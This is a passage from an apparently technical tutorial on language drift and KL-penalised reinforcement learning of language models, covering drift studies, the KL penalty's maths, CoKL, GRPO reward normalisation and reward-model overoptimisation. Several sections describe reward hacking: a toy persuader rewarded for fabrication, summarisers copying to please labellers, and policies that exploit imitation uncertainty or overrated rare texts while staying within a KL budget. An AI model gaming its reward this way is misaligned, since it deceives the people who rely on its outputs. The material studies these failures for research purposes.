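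They distinguish three kinds of drift. Structural drift is bad grammar, which they measure with the log-probability of the message under a language model. Semantic drift is a description that doesn't fit the picture. Pragmatic drift occurs when the speaker and its partner read more into a message than a person would. To isolate pragmatic drift, they let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was fluent and true. As they allowed more parts of both agents to learn together, the agents' success with each other rose from 88% to 96%, while success with people fell from 92% to 88%. In one case the message "Mike has a hat" was true of both scenes, yet the trained listener picked the right one. Neither a language-modelling reward nor grounding in the target picture would detect this kind of drift.

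In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) returned to the translation game with a method that needs no extra reward. They copy the current policy (the student) to make a teacher, and briefly train the teacher on the task. The teacher then translates a batch of sentences, the student learns to imitate those translations, and the cycle repeats. The idea comes from research on how human languages pass between generations. A learner who sees a limited number of examples picks up regular patterns more easily than irregular ones.

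Training on the task alone raised the German score by 11.3 BLEU and cut the English score by 10.2. A length cap like the one in the original experiment reduced the English drop to 6.0. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 and kept the English score at its starting level, but the English score dropped sharply when the researchers switched back to ordinary training partway through.

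They compared this with mixing human translations into the training, much as the designers of the 2017 negotiators had done. A high weight on the human text protected the English but lowered the German score by up to 3.6 points. A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found that the mixed training also collapsed suddenly after about 150,000 steps, and that a higher weight only delayed the collapse. The collapse came just as the updates for the task and those for the human text began to point in opposite directions. Seeded iterated learning had a different weakness, which was that its students gave lower probability to real human translations. Adding human text to the teacher's training avoided the collapse and gave the best English score of all.

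A different approach is to use the same words in more than one task. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) studies an instructor that sends commands and an executor that carries them out. In the simplest game, the instructor sees a triangle or a square and says "push red" or "push blue", and the executor pushes a button. Each agent has one adjustable number, its probability of using the words in the expected way. If the two numbers sum to less than 1, training makes both agents swap the meanings of the commands.

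Suppose the executor starts at 0.7 and the instructor at 0.2. The instructor mostly sends the wrong command, so the executor earns more by disobeying, and its number falls faster than the instructor's rises. The pair ends up with a perfect score, but "push red" now means blue. Now suppose there is a second instructor, also starting at 0.2, whose task pairs the shapes with the opposite buttons. At first, the two instructors' effects on the executor cancel out. Each instructor adapts to what the executor already does, and from then on the executor earns more by obeying both. Jacob and colleagues prove that an executor starting above 0.5 never drifts in this setting, but the proof covers only these one-number agents.

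They also tested the idea in a strategy game in which the instructor chooses from 500 commands written by people. Training one executor on three versions of the rules made it easier for others to work with. Paired with an instructor that had learned only from human games, it won 60.7% of the time, against 48.4% for an executor trained on a single version. Some drift remained, because spearmen were slightly stronger than swordsmen under the original rules. An executor that misread "swordman" as "spearman" therefore tended to win, and the word's meaning shifted toward "spearman". A language-modelling reward would not have corrected this, since every command was already a normal English phrase.

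The KL penalty has been by far the most influential of these remedies. Lazaridou and colleagues used it as one baseline among several, but by 2022 Korbak and colleagues described it as part of the popular recipe for training on human feedback. Seeded iterated learning has not become standard, although researchers have since tried a related cycle on a chatbot with seven billion parameters, periodically resetting the policy to a running average of its earlier parameters. Jacob and colleagues' result is still mostly a theoretical result about small games. The term "language drift" is still in use, and Sullivan and Koller cite Lazaridou and colleagues when they define it for current reasoning models in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026).

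## Penalising distance from the starting model

With a language-modelling reward, the best policy still sends the same message every time. The KL penalty prevents this by also counting how often the policy itself writes a message. For a message y with task reward r(y), the penalized reward is:

R(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/ρ(y))

Here π is the policy and ρ is the reference model. A message loses 0.693β if the policy is twice as likely as the reference model to write it, and gains the same amount if the policy is half as likely. The average of log(π/ρ) over the policy's own messages is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. In the usual set-up, which Lambert describes, the frozen reference model computes log-probabilities for the text that the policy has just produced, and the training software uses them to calculate the penalty.

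Splitting the logarithm shows what the penalty consists of:

R(y) = r(y) + β log ρ(y) − β log π(y)

The middle term is the language-modelling reward, computed with the reference model. The average of the last term is β times the policy's entropy. Entropy is zero for a policy that always sends the same message and grows as the policy spreads its probability more evenly. The KL penalty is therefore a language-modelling reward plus an entropy bonus, both with weight β.

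### The best policy under the penalty

Since r equals β log e^(r/β), the penalized reward can be written as a single logarithm:

R(y) = −β log [π(y) / (ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β))]

The quantities ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to one over all messages. If Z is their sum, dividing by Z turns them into a proper distribution:

π*(y) = ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this and averaging over the policy's messages gives:

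average R = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best possible policy. Ziegler and colleagues stated this result without a derivation, and Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues proved it in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof and notes that the same argument underlies variational inference, a standard way of approximating distributions that are hard to compute.

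The formula is easiest to use as a ratio of two messages:

π*(a)/π*(b) = ρ(a)/ρ(b) × e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Each extra β of reward multiplies a message's odds by e, about 2.72. In the toy example, the reference model is nine times as likely to send the honest argument as the fabrication, but the fabrication gets 0.3 more reward. At β = 0.1, that extra reward multiplies the fabrication's odds by e³, about 20, making it more than twice as likely as the honest argument.

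| β | Honest argument | Fabrication | Gibberish | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.0% | 13.0% | 0.02% | 0.54 | 0.005 nats |
| 0.1 | 30.8% | 68.7% | 0.5% | 0.71 | 1.01 nats |
| 0.02 | under 0.001% | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0.99 | 8.73 nats |

The most likely message changes at β ≈ 0.136 and again at β ≈ 0.029. The best message under the language-modelling reward changed at the same values, because π* also ranks messages by r + β log ρ. The entropy bonus only makes each change gradual.

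Both halves of the penalty, the language-modelling reward and the entropy bonus, are necessary. At β = 0.1, the policy would produce the fabrication every time without the entropy bonus. Without the language-modelling reward, it would produce gibberish 88% of the time, because nothing would penalise gibberish for being rare in ordinary writing.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, which combines a prior belief with new evidence. The reference model is the prior, e^(r/β) is the evidence that a text is good, and π* is the updated belief. In their example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, e^r is that probability, so the best policy writes what the reference model would write, given that the text is inoffensive.

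Filtering can produce the same distribution without any training. For the toy persuader at β = 0.1, we could sample from the reference model and keep all gibberish, 13.5% of fabrications and 0.67% of honest arguments. These rates are e^(r/β), scaled so that the highest is 1. Out of 10,000 samples, the reference model produces about 9,000 honest arguments, 999 fabrications and one piece of gibberish. We would keep about 61, 135 and 1 of them, which gives the percentages in the table. Filtering discards 98% of the samples, while training is meant to make the model produce the filtered distribution directly.

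This separates two problems that can look the same. Either π* is not what the practitioner wanted, or training has failed to reach it. The fabrications at β = 0.1 are part of π* itself, so removing them would require a different reward, reference model or weight, rather than longer training or a better algorithm.

Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training, because reward maximization without a divergence term ruins the text, whereas some methods that minimize a divergence work well without being reinforcement learning. That is a fair point about the importance of the divergence term, but it doesn't change what a practitioner using the penalty has to compute. They also concede that their account gives little help with choosing settings and doesn't explain why others have observed the average reward rising roughly with the square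 root of the KL divergence. If that relationship holds, doubling the improvement in reward requires four times the divergence.

### The penalty in preference training

Ziegler and colleagues took the KL penalty from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues and brought it into training from human preferences. It acted as an entropy bonus and protected against errors in the reward model. In their story-continuation tasks, it also defined part of the goal. The instructions asked labellers to choose the most positive or most vividly descriptive continuation, but did not mention whether it made sense or stuck to the story. The researchers relied on the penalty for both.

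Ziegler et al. (2019) studied the trade-off between reward and divergence from the reference model, using a 124-million-parameter model that wrote 24-token continuations. The reward was a sentiment classifier's log-odds that the text was positive. Since the best policy has a known formula, they could estimate the highest reward possible at each level of divergence by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the divergence penalty. Their trained policies fell well short of this limit after two million continuations, the number used in the main experiments, but further training closed most of the gap. Allowing more divergence kept raising the reward but made the samples less natural. At high divergences they could no longer estimate the limit, because the reference model almost never produces the texts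 that are most likely under the best policy.

The gibberish quoted earlier came from training on this reward without the penalty. Adding an entropy bonus to reward varied output did not fix it. Adding that bonus is in effect the same as applying the penalty without its log ρ term.

For the tasks with human labels, "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used a model with 774 million parameters. It adjusted the penalty weight β automatically to hold the divergence from the original model at 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 nats for descriptiveness, or about 0.4 and 0.25 nats per token. With 5,000 human comparisons for each task, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. The printed samples are readable, ordinary fiction, though characters in the sentiment model's samples smile often.

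The same researchers' summarization results show that the penalty can fail to stop a model from overusing something it already does. They told labellers to mark down inaccurate summaries but not copied ones, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. The policy ended up copying whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people in 96% and 84% of comparisons, which the researchers took as a sign that the labellers were mostly checking for copying. The original model already copied sometimes, so reinforcement learning could make copying much more common without producing text to which the reference model gave low probability. Still, the researchers judged 26 of 30 of the policy's summaries accurate on Reddit posts and 29 of 30 on news, compared with 6 of 30 for the original model on each.

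### Which way round to measure the divergence

The penalty so far uses reverse KL, KL(π‖ρ), which is an average over what the policy writes. Forward KL, KL(ρ‖π), is an average over what the reference model writes. The two can differ greatly for the same policy, as two versions of the toy persuader show.

| Policy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Always sends the honest argument | 0.11 nats | infinite |
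| Sends gibberish half the time and otherwise writes like the reference model | 3.91 nats | 0.69 nats |

Forward KL is infinite for the honest persuader because it never fabricates and the reference model sometimes does. It is low for the persuader that often sends gibberish because that policy can still produce everything the reference model usually writes. Reverse KL is therefore better at preventing new nonsense and forward KL is better at preserving old abilities, though neither measures whether those abilities are worth preserving.

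Reverse and forward KL also need different data. Reverse KL uses text sampled from the current policy and scored by the reference model. For forward KL, practitioners can sample text from the reference model once before training, then train the policy to keep assigning those samples high probability.

Forward KL also allows a freer choice of target distribution. In their distribution-matching paper, Korbak and colleagues compare the KL penalty with methods that define a target distribution explicitly and then minimize the forward KL from it. The target can include a condition on the outputs as a whole, such as that half of all texts mention a woman, which a reward that scores one text at a time can't express. With the KL penalty, the reward and β determine the target indirectly, and Korbak and colleagues object that β has no clear meaning of its own.

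### In the reward or in the loss

A practitioner can subtract the penalty from the reward before the policy-gradient step, or add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes by adjusting the model's parameters. Implementing the second option carelessly can remove the penalty altogether.

The penalized reward contains log π, so it changes whenever the parameters change. The gradient of its expected value, the direction of steepest increase, has two parts. The first treats the penalty as a fixed score and makes high-scoring texts more likely. The second accounts for how the penalty changes with the parameters, and Korbak and colleagues' distribution-matching paper shows that it averages to zero over the policy's samples. When the penalty is in the reward, the software can therefore compute only the first part, treating the penalty like any other score.

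If the software instead puts log(π/ρ) for each sampled text into the loss and differentiates it directly, it computes only the part that averages to zero. Take the earlier policy that answers yes with probability 0.9 and no with probability 0.1, while the reference model gives each 0.5. Suppose one adjustable number, the log-odds of yes, controls the policy. Raising it slightly changes log π(yes) at a rate of 0.1 and log π(no) at a rate of −0.9. The two calculations are:

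- **In the loss, differentiated directly:** 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0
- **As a score in the reward:** 0.9 × 0.588 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−1.609) × (−0.9) = 0.198

The figures 0.588 and −1.609 are the log-ratios for yes and no. The true rate of change of the KL divergence is 0.198, so only the second calculation pulls the policy back towards the reference model, while the first just adds noise. The bug is hard to notice because the average divergence in the training log would still be correct.

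Computing KL divergence from the probabilities of all possible next tokens, as Samuel and colleagues advise, also helps here. Differentiating that full calculation gives 0.198 in this example, so it is safe to put in the loss. In longer texts, it still doesn't account for how an early token changes which contexts the policy reaches later, where the divergence may be larger. A penalty in the reward accounts for this if each token gets credit for the penalties that follow it, but the updates are noisier. Forward KL avoids the problem because its samples come from a frozen model and don't depend on the policy's parameters.

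Whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss also changes how strongly a given β acts. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This division also rescales a penalty that is part of the reward, but not one added to the loss. When a group's rewards have a standard deviation of only 0.01, the division multiplies the task signal by 100, so a β of 0.1 in the loss acts like 0.001 on the original scale. Copying β from another paper is therefore risky unless the penalty is in the same place.

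### Constraining only the correct answers

A penalty on all of the model's output also preserves the reference model's mistakes. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and a correct answer earns one point. At β = 0.5, the best policy is correct 76% of the time under a reverse KL penalty and 71% under a forward one, even if the model could learn to be correct every time. A smaller β brings both figures closer to 100% but protects general language ability less.

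*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an August paper from the Chinese company Meituan and Nanyang Technological University, proposes penalizing less of the output instead. The researchers split forward KL into changes in the share of correct answers, changes in the mix of correct answers and changes in the mix of wrong answers. Their method, Correctness-Conditioned KL Regularization (CoKL), penalizes only changes in the mix of correct answers:

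CoKL penalty = KL(ρ⁺‖π⁺)

Here ρ⁺ and π⁺ are the two models' distributions over correct answers alone. For example, the reference model might solve a problem by algebra 20% of the time, by geometry 10% of the time, and get it wrong otherwise. The penalty is then zero for a policy that is always right and uses algebra twice as often as geometry, but infinite for a policy that never uses geometry.

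Before training on a new task, the reference model writes eight answers to each of 512 practice problems from an earlier task. A program checks the answers and discards problems with no correct ones. During training, the loss makes the reference model's correct answers more likely and the policy's own correct answers less likely. These two effects cancel on average when both models produce the same mix of correct answers. If the policy gets all eight of its answers wrong, only the first effect remains, and it pulls the policy back towards correct answers. This happened in 16% of groups for the smallest model tested and 3% for the largest. The researchers note that the term for the policy's own answers is built to give the right gradient, but its value is not an unbiased estimate of the quantity it stands for. Monitoring the divergence during training therefore requires a separate measurement.

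They trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model on mathematics for 200 steps and then on general chat for 600 or 800 steps. The penalties applied only to mathematics problems mixed into the chat training. The mathematics figures below are the average percentage of correct answers across three tests, and the chat figures are scores from a reward model.

| Chat training | 0.6B maths | 0.6B chat | 1.7B maths | 1.7B chat | 4B maths | 4B chat |
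|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 45.9 | −12.9 | 58.6 | −8.9 | 69.8 | −5.1 |
| No penalty | 4.1 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 56.0 | 49.1 |
| Reverse KL, all answers | 34.4 | 61.1 | 41.2 | 38.3 | 23.6 | 37.3 |
| Forward KL, all answers | 35.8 | 67.6 | 52.1 | 36.6 | 62.3 | 50.0 |
| Practice on correct answers | 36.8 | 69.3 | 52.2 | 36.7 | 62.2 | 51.1 |
| CoKL | 36.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 38.1 | 62.2 | 51.3 |

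Without a penalty, the smallest model lost nearly all its mathematical ability. With CoKL, it kept most of that ability and did no worse at chat. The researchers rescaled both measures to weigh them equally, and CoKL had the best combined score at every model size, by 2.4, 2.4 and 1.4 points on a scale where 100 would mean full retention and full learning.

CoKL has only a small lead over training on the reference model's correct answers. In mathematics, the two were within half a point at every model size. In chat, CoKL's lead shrank from 5.1 points to 1.4 and then 0.2 as the models grew, which the researchers attribute to milder forgetting in the larger models. They report repeated runs with different random seeds only for a small simulated problem with 200 possible answers, where CoKL preserved more of the correct answers than other penalties did at similar accuracy. The strongest evidence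 here is therefore for forward KL and training on old problems in general, and the case for CoKL's extra term rests mostly on results from the smallest model.

A poorly chosen weight could explain why reverse KL did far worse than no penalty at 4B. The researchers chose every penalty's weight using only the 1.7B model, and for reverse KL they tried just 0.001, 0.01 and 1.

The first training step on the smallest model took 323 seconds with CoKL, 293 to 314 seconds with the other penalties, and 205 seconds without a penalty.

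For a persuader, the main difficulty is deciding what counts as correct. The paper suggests applying a threshold when scores are continuous. With a threshold of 0.7 in the toy example, the fabrication and the gibberish would count as correct and the honest argument would not. The best policy would then fabricate 99.9% of the time, send gibberish the other 0.1%, and incur no penalty for abandoning honesty. CoKL would need a separate check on whether the message is true, and anyone who had one could also use it in the task reward.

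### What a small divergence still allows

People often treat a low KL divergence as a sign that a policy is safe to use. What it actually limits is how much more common something can become, and the limit depends on how common it was to begin with. If an event has probability q under the reference model and p under the policy, then:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL(π‖ρ)

A divergence of one nat allows gibberish to rise from 0.01% to at most about 16%, and fabrication from 10% to at most 69%. The toy persuader at β = 0.1 is almost exactly at the 69% limit.

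Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper objection in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. The reference model only imitates the people we trust, so a policy can be close to the model without being close to them. Suppose a group of writers never fabricates, but a model trained on their work does so 1% of the time and otherwise writes as they do. The writers' divergence from the model is only 0.01 nats, and a policy identical to the model has zero divergence from it. But the policy's divergence from the writers is infinite, because it sometimes does something they never do.

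Cohen and colleagues then show how a capable policy could exploit the imitation's uncertainty. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which gives some weight to every computer program that could have produced the observed human behaviour, and more weight to shorter programs. One program describes how people normally act. Another describes the same behaviour until an event that has never happened before, and maximal pursuit of reward afterwards. Both fit the past equally well, so the data so far cannot separate them. If the second program is 100 bits longer, it has at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the first one's weight.

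That is small but not negligible, because KL divergence is logarithmic. Once the event occurs, a policy can follow the second program indefinitely with a total divergence of at most 100 bits, or 69 nats. Over 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.007 nats per token, far below the 0.4 that Ziegler and colleagues allowed in their sentiment task. More training data helps only by making new events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement is extremely slow. They compare it to self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions missing from even enormous datasets.

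This argument shows that such a policy exists within the allowed divergence, but not that training would find it, and real language models only roughly resemble ideal Bayesian imitators. To test the idea in practice, the researchers trained a model with reinforcement learning, using Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, as the reference. They found that the reference model tended not to give simple behaviours very low probabilities, and that the policy exploited this. They describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic, and say that systems in 2024 were too weak to show the full failure. As an alternative, they propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what a person would do. This would avoid the problem in theory, but nobody yet has a practical version to test.

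In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) look at errors in the reward instead. They write the measured reward as true value plus error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, a policy can have an arbitrarily high measured reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model while being no more useful than that model.

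A policy can raise its average score while staying close to the reference model by very rarely writing texts that the reward greatly overrates. Suppose the reference model's chance of producing a text that scores above a threshold t is 1/t³, and a policy raises that chance to 10/t, which adds about 10 points or more to its average score. For t = 1,000, the policy writes such texts 1% of the time and its divergence is 0.15 nats. For t = 1,000,000, it writes them 0.001% of the time and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. The penalty therefore approaches zero as the threshold rises, but the gain does not shrink. If the reference model's chance were e⁻ᵗ, which is light-tailed, the same change would produce a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

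This can't happen with a judge whose scores run only from 0 to 1, because no text can be overrated by more than one point. The danger is greater with unbounded rewards, such as log-odds or the output of many reward models. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings that one of the models would greatly overrate. A policy that produced the best string they found 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 in average reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it can't rule out worse ones. They also say that training with a fixed β would probably not settle on a near-zero-divergence policy of this kind, since their theorem shows only that such policies exist.

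Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty works well if reward errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit. Reducing β can then raise the true value without limit. But other researchers have found that true quality falls when a policy moves too far from the starting model, and Kwa and colleagues think this is because the independence condition fails in practice. It certainly fails for the toy persuader, where the judge overrates precisely the messages that are false or meaningless.

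The penalty may have little advantage over stopping training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that, at the same KL divergence, training with an explicit penalty produces more measured reward than training without one, but no more true reward. It also says that, in practice, the penalty often gives much the same result as training without it and stopping once the divergence reaches a chosen limit.

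## Setting the weights between task and language

Every preservation term needs a weight, and published values differ widely. Ziegler and colleagues set the KL penalty's β to 0.1 for summarizing news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, while a 2025 NVIDIA recipe uses 0.0001. One reason is that β sets how much task reward the policy must gain to make up for one nat of divergence, so the right value depends on the reward's scale. If a judge switches from scoring between 0 and 1 to scoring between 0 and 100, β must be 100 times larger to have the same effect.

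| Method | What the practitioner sets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | β | The same β can give very different results from run to run |
| Sweep | A list of values of β to try | Each value takes a whole training run |
| KL target | The divergence to aim for | Divergence doesn't measure quality |
| Constraint with a learned multiplier | The level that each reward should reach | Good levels are hard to find |
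| Early stopping | A quality measure and a stopping rule | Several rewards can go bad at different times |

It makes sense to space the weights in a sweep by factors of three or ten, train with each, and keep the run with the highest task reward among those that pass the coherence and benchmark checks. de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024), in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, searched starting values between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarded every run whose final KL divergence exceeded 20. In their experience, larger divergences were associated with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

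### Holding the divergence at a target

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose the divergence and let a simple controller find β:

error = (current KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

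Suppose the divergence is 12 nats and the target is 8. The relative error is 0.5, which the controller clips to 0.2, so β rises by 2% in that step. Without clipping, it would rise by 5%. If the divergence stays that high, β doubles after 35 steps. At 8.4 nats, the error is 0.05 and β rises by 0.5%. When the divergence is below the target, β falls, which lets the policy diverge more. Clipping keeps one noisy measurement from changing β much, but it makes the controller slow to react to a sudden jump in divergence.

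Meeting the KL target doesn't guarantee good text. With a KL divergence of eight nats, a policy can open every message with a phrase that the reference model would use once in 3,000 tries.

### How much divergence a reward model can stand

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can move before its training reward stops being a useful guide. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preference labels, then trained policies to maximize the proxies' scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

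For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

gold score = d × (a − b ln d), where d = √KL

The coefficients a and b depend on the reward model. With made-up values of a = 0.4 and b = 0.15, the gold score is 0.59 at 4 nats, peaks at 0.79 at 28 nats, falls to 0.55 at 100 nats and returns to zero at about 207 nats. In general, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), so a smaller b allows much more training before quality falls.

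Larger reward models and more data both gave better gold scores, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely helped. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

The researchers also tried best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The formula for this method is d × (a − bd). They chose it using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL target that suits one method may not suit the other.

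In these experiments, the KL penalty acted much like early stopping. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement-learning runs. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their training method already limited how far each update could move the policy from a recent copy of itself, and they do not know why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty. They did not test for forgetting, so their result does not show whether a penalty protects skills that the reward model never scores.

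The curves are from 2022, but later work has mostly supported the general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of preference data should affect the divergence. In their simplified model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution, and the improvement over the starting policy is at most:

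σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The bound combines two limits. First, a policy within K nats of the starting policy can't raise the average true reward by more than σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the policy can't do better than the best relevant response among them.

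Allowing more divergence than the data support therefore has no benefit and risks exploiting errors in the reward model. 5,000 comparisons support 9.2 nats of divergence when p is 1, and 300,000 support 13.3. Sixty times as much data allows only about four more nats and raises the bound by 20%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. They selected or reweighted responses instead of training a policy with reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning uses more divergence. I would therefore increase the KL target slowly as the data grows, but I would not use the formula's numbers as targets.

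### Weights that change during training

Early stopping is harder with several rewards, because one may stop being a good guide before another does. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues studied this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024), using the small model GPT-2 on everyday dialogue. One reward measured word overlap between the model's reply and a human reply, and the other whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other text measures served as the true score.

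They first trained on each reward and noted where the true score began to fall, which they call the proxy point. Their best method then keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model, on condition that each reward reaches its proxy point and goes no further. Each reward has a multiplier that training adjusts according to:

change in multiplier ∝ proxy point − current average reward

If the proxy point is 0.50 and the current average is 0.45, the multiplier rises and training puts more weight on that reward. If the average is 0.55, the multiplier falls and can become negative, in which case training pushes the reward back down. The researchers kept the weights between −1 and 1 because the updates could otherwise become unstable.

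The method got a better true score than a fixed mixture of rewards when both had ten preliminary runs for tuning. It also held up better when training lasted three times as long. Proxy points 10% too high or too low gave worse results. Because the rewards were correlated, the best pair of points differed from those found by studying each reward alone, and finding that pair required access to the true score. A variant searched for the points within a single run, but the range of good values was small enough that the search might have started near one. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) re-implemented the method with one learned reward model, minimizing the KL divergence.

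de Langis and colleagues adjusted the weights for each text instead. They trained Llama 2 7B to write in two styles at once, such as negative and informal, with a classifier scoring each style. The weight of each classifier depends on the size of its loss gradient, which is larger when the target style is missing. If one classifier gives its style a probability of 0.9 and the other gives 0.3, their weights are 0.125 and 0.875. The style that is lagging gets most of the attention.

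| Reward | Texts with both styles | Perplexity | Repeated word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier probabilities | 38.5% | 76.6 | 28.0% |
| Raw classifier scores | 52.7% | 98.9 | 16.5% |
| +1 or −1 for each style | 56.8% | 32.3 | 28.0% |
| Dynamic weights | 60.3% | 31.5 | 16.7% |

Dynamic weights did best overall for this pair of styles, but for negative and formal text the results were mixed compared with the simple +1 or −1 reward. The trained models also changed factual claims when continuing Wikipedia sentences, and neither classifier measured this. Both methods are now mainly of historical interest, since more recent work has focused on how GRPO handles several rewards.

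### Rewards on different scales

GRPO usually adds the rewards together before subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can hide how much better one response is than another. With two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, totals of 0 and 1 produce training signals of −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 produce the same signals, although the better response now satisfies both criteria.

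GDPO normalizes each reward separately, adds the results, and then rescales across the whole batch. Over five runs training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted answers, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) uses the same approach for a format reward that the model quickly learned to satisfy and that then dominated the total.

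*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sum of the rewards but changes what GRPO divides it by. In its three-reward example, the reward with the largest scale accounts for 91% of the total variance. CorrGRPO replaces the total variance with the sum of the correlations between the rewards, which doesn't depend on scale. On four coding tests, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with CorrGRPO solved an average of 51.5% of problems, compared with 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO.

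However, this divisor is the same for every response in a group, so it changes the size of the update but not the balance between rewards. In the three-reward example, every signal becomes 1.7 times as large, and the large-scale reward still has the most influence on which response wins. When a persuader's language reward far outweighs the judge's score, GDPO or better-chosen weights address the problem more directly.

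Separate normalization can amplify the noise in a reward. If the fluency scores of four messages are 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99, the best message gets a signal of 1.22 after normalization, the same as if the scores had been 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The policy would be trained on differences that no reader could notice. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division by the standard deviation improved both quality and variety when the reward was detailed but noisy, and made little difference for right-or-wrong mathematics rewards. But when Liu and colleagues left out this division from GRPO in the tool-calling task, none of the model's answers had the correct format. Whether to divide by the standard deviation therefore has to depend on how reliable each reward is.

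Lowering a weight may also do less than expected. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit, because being brief was much easier than being correct. The share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, did not clearly rise until the weight was cut to 0.25.

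### Adding rewards or setting a minimum

Even with well-chosen scales, summing the rewards lets the policy make up for bad language with more persuasion. Suppose a judge scores persuasion and a separate rater scores coherence, both from 0 to 1. One possible reward is the persuasion score plus half the coherence score. Another equals the persuasion score if coherence is at least 0.8 and is 0 otherwise.

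| Message | Persuasion | Coherence | Added reward | Reward with a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear argument | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| Rougher argument | 0.65 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| Impressive-sounding rambling | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0 |

When the two rewards are added, the rambling message gets the highest total. It scores 0.60 lower than the clear argument on coherence, which lowers its total by only 0.30, and 0.35 higher on persuasion. A weight of 0.6 would reverse this result, but a slightly more persuasive rambling message could still come out ahead. The clear and rougher arguments get the same total, so training doesn't favor either. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that GRPO can't distinguish between responses with the same weighted sum.

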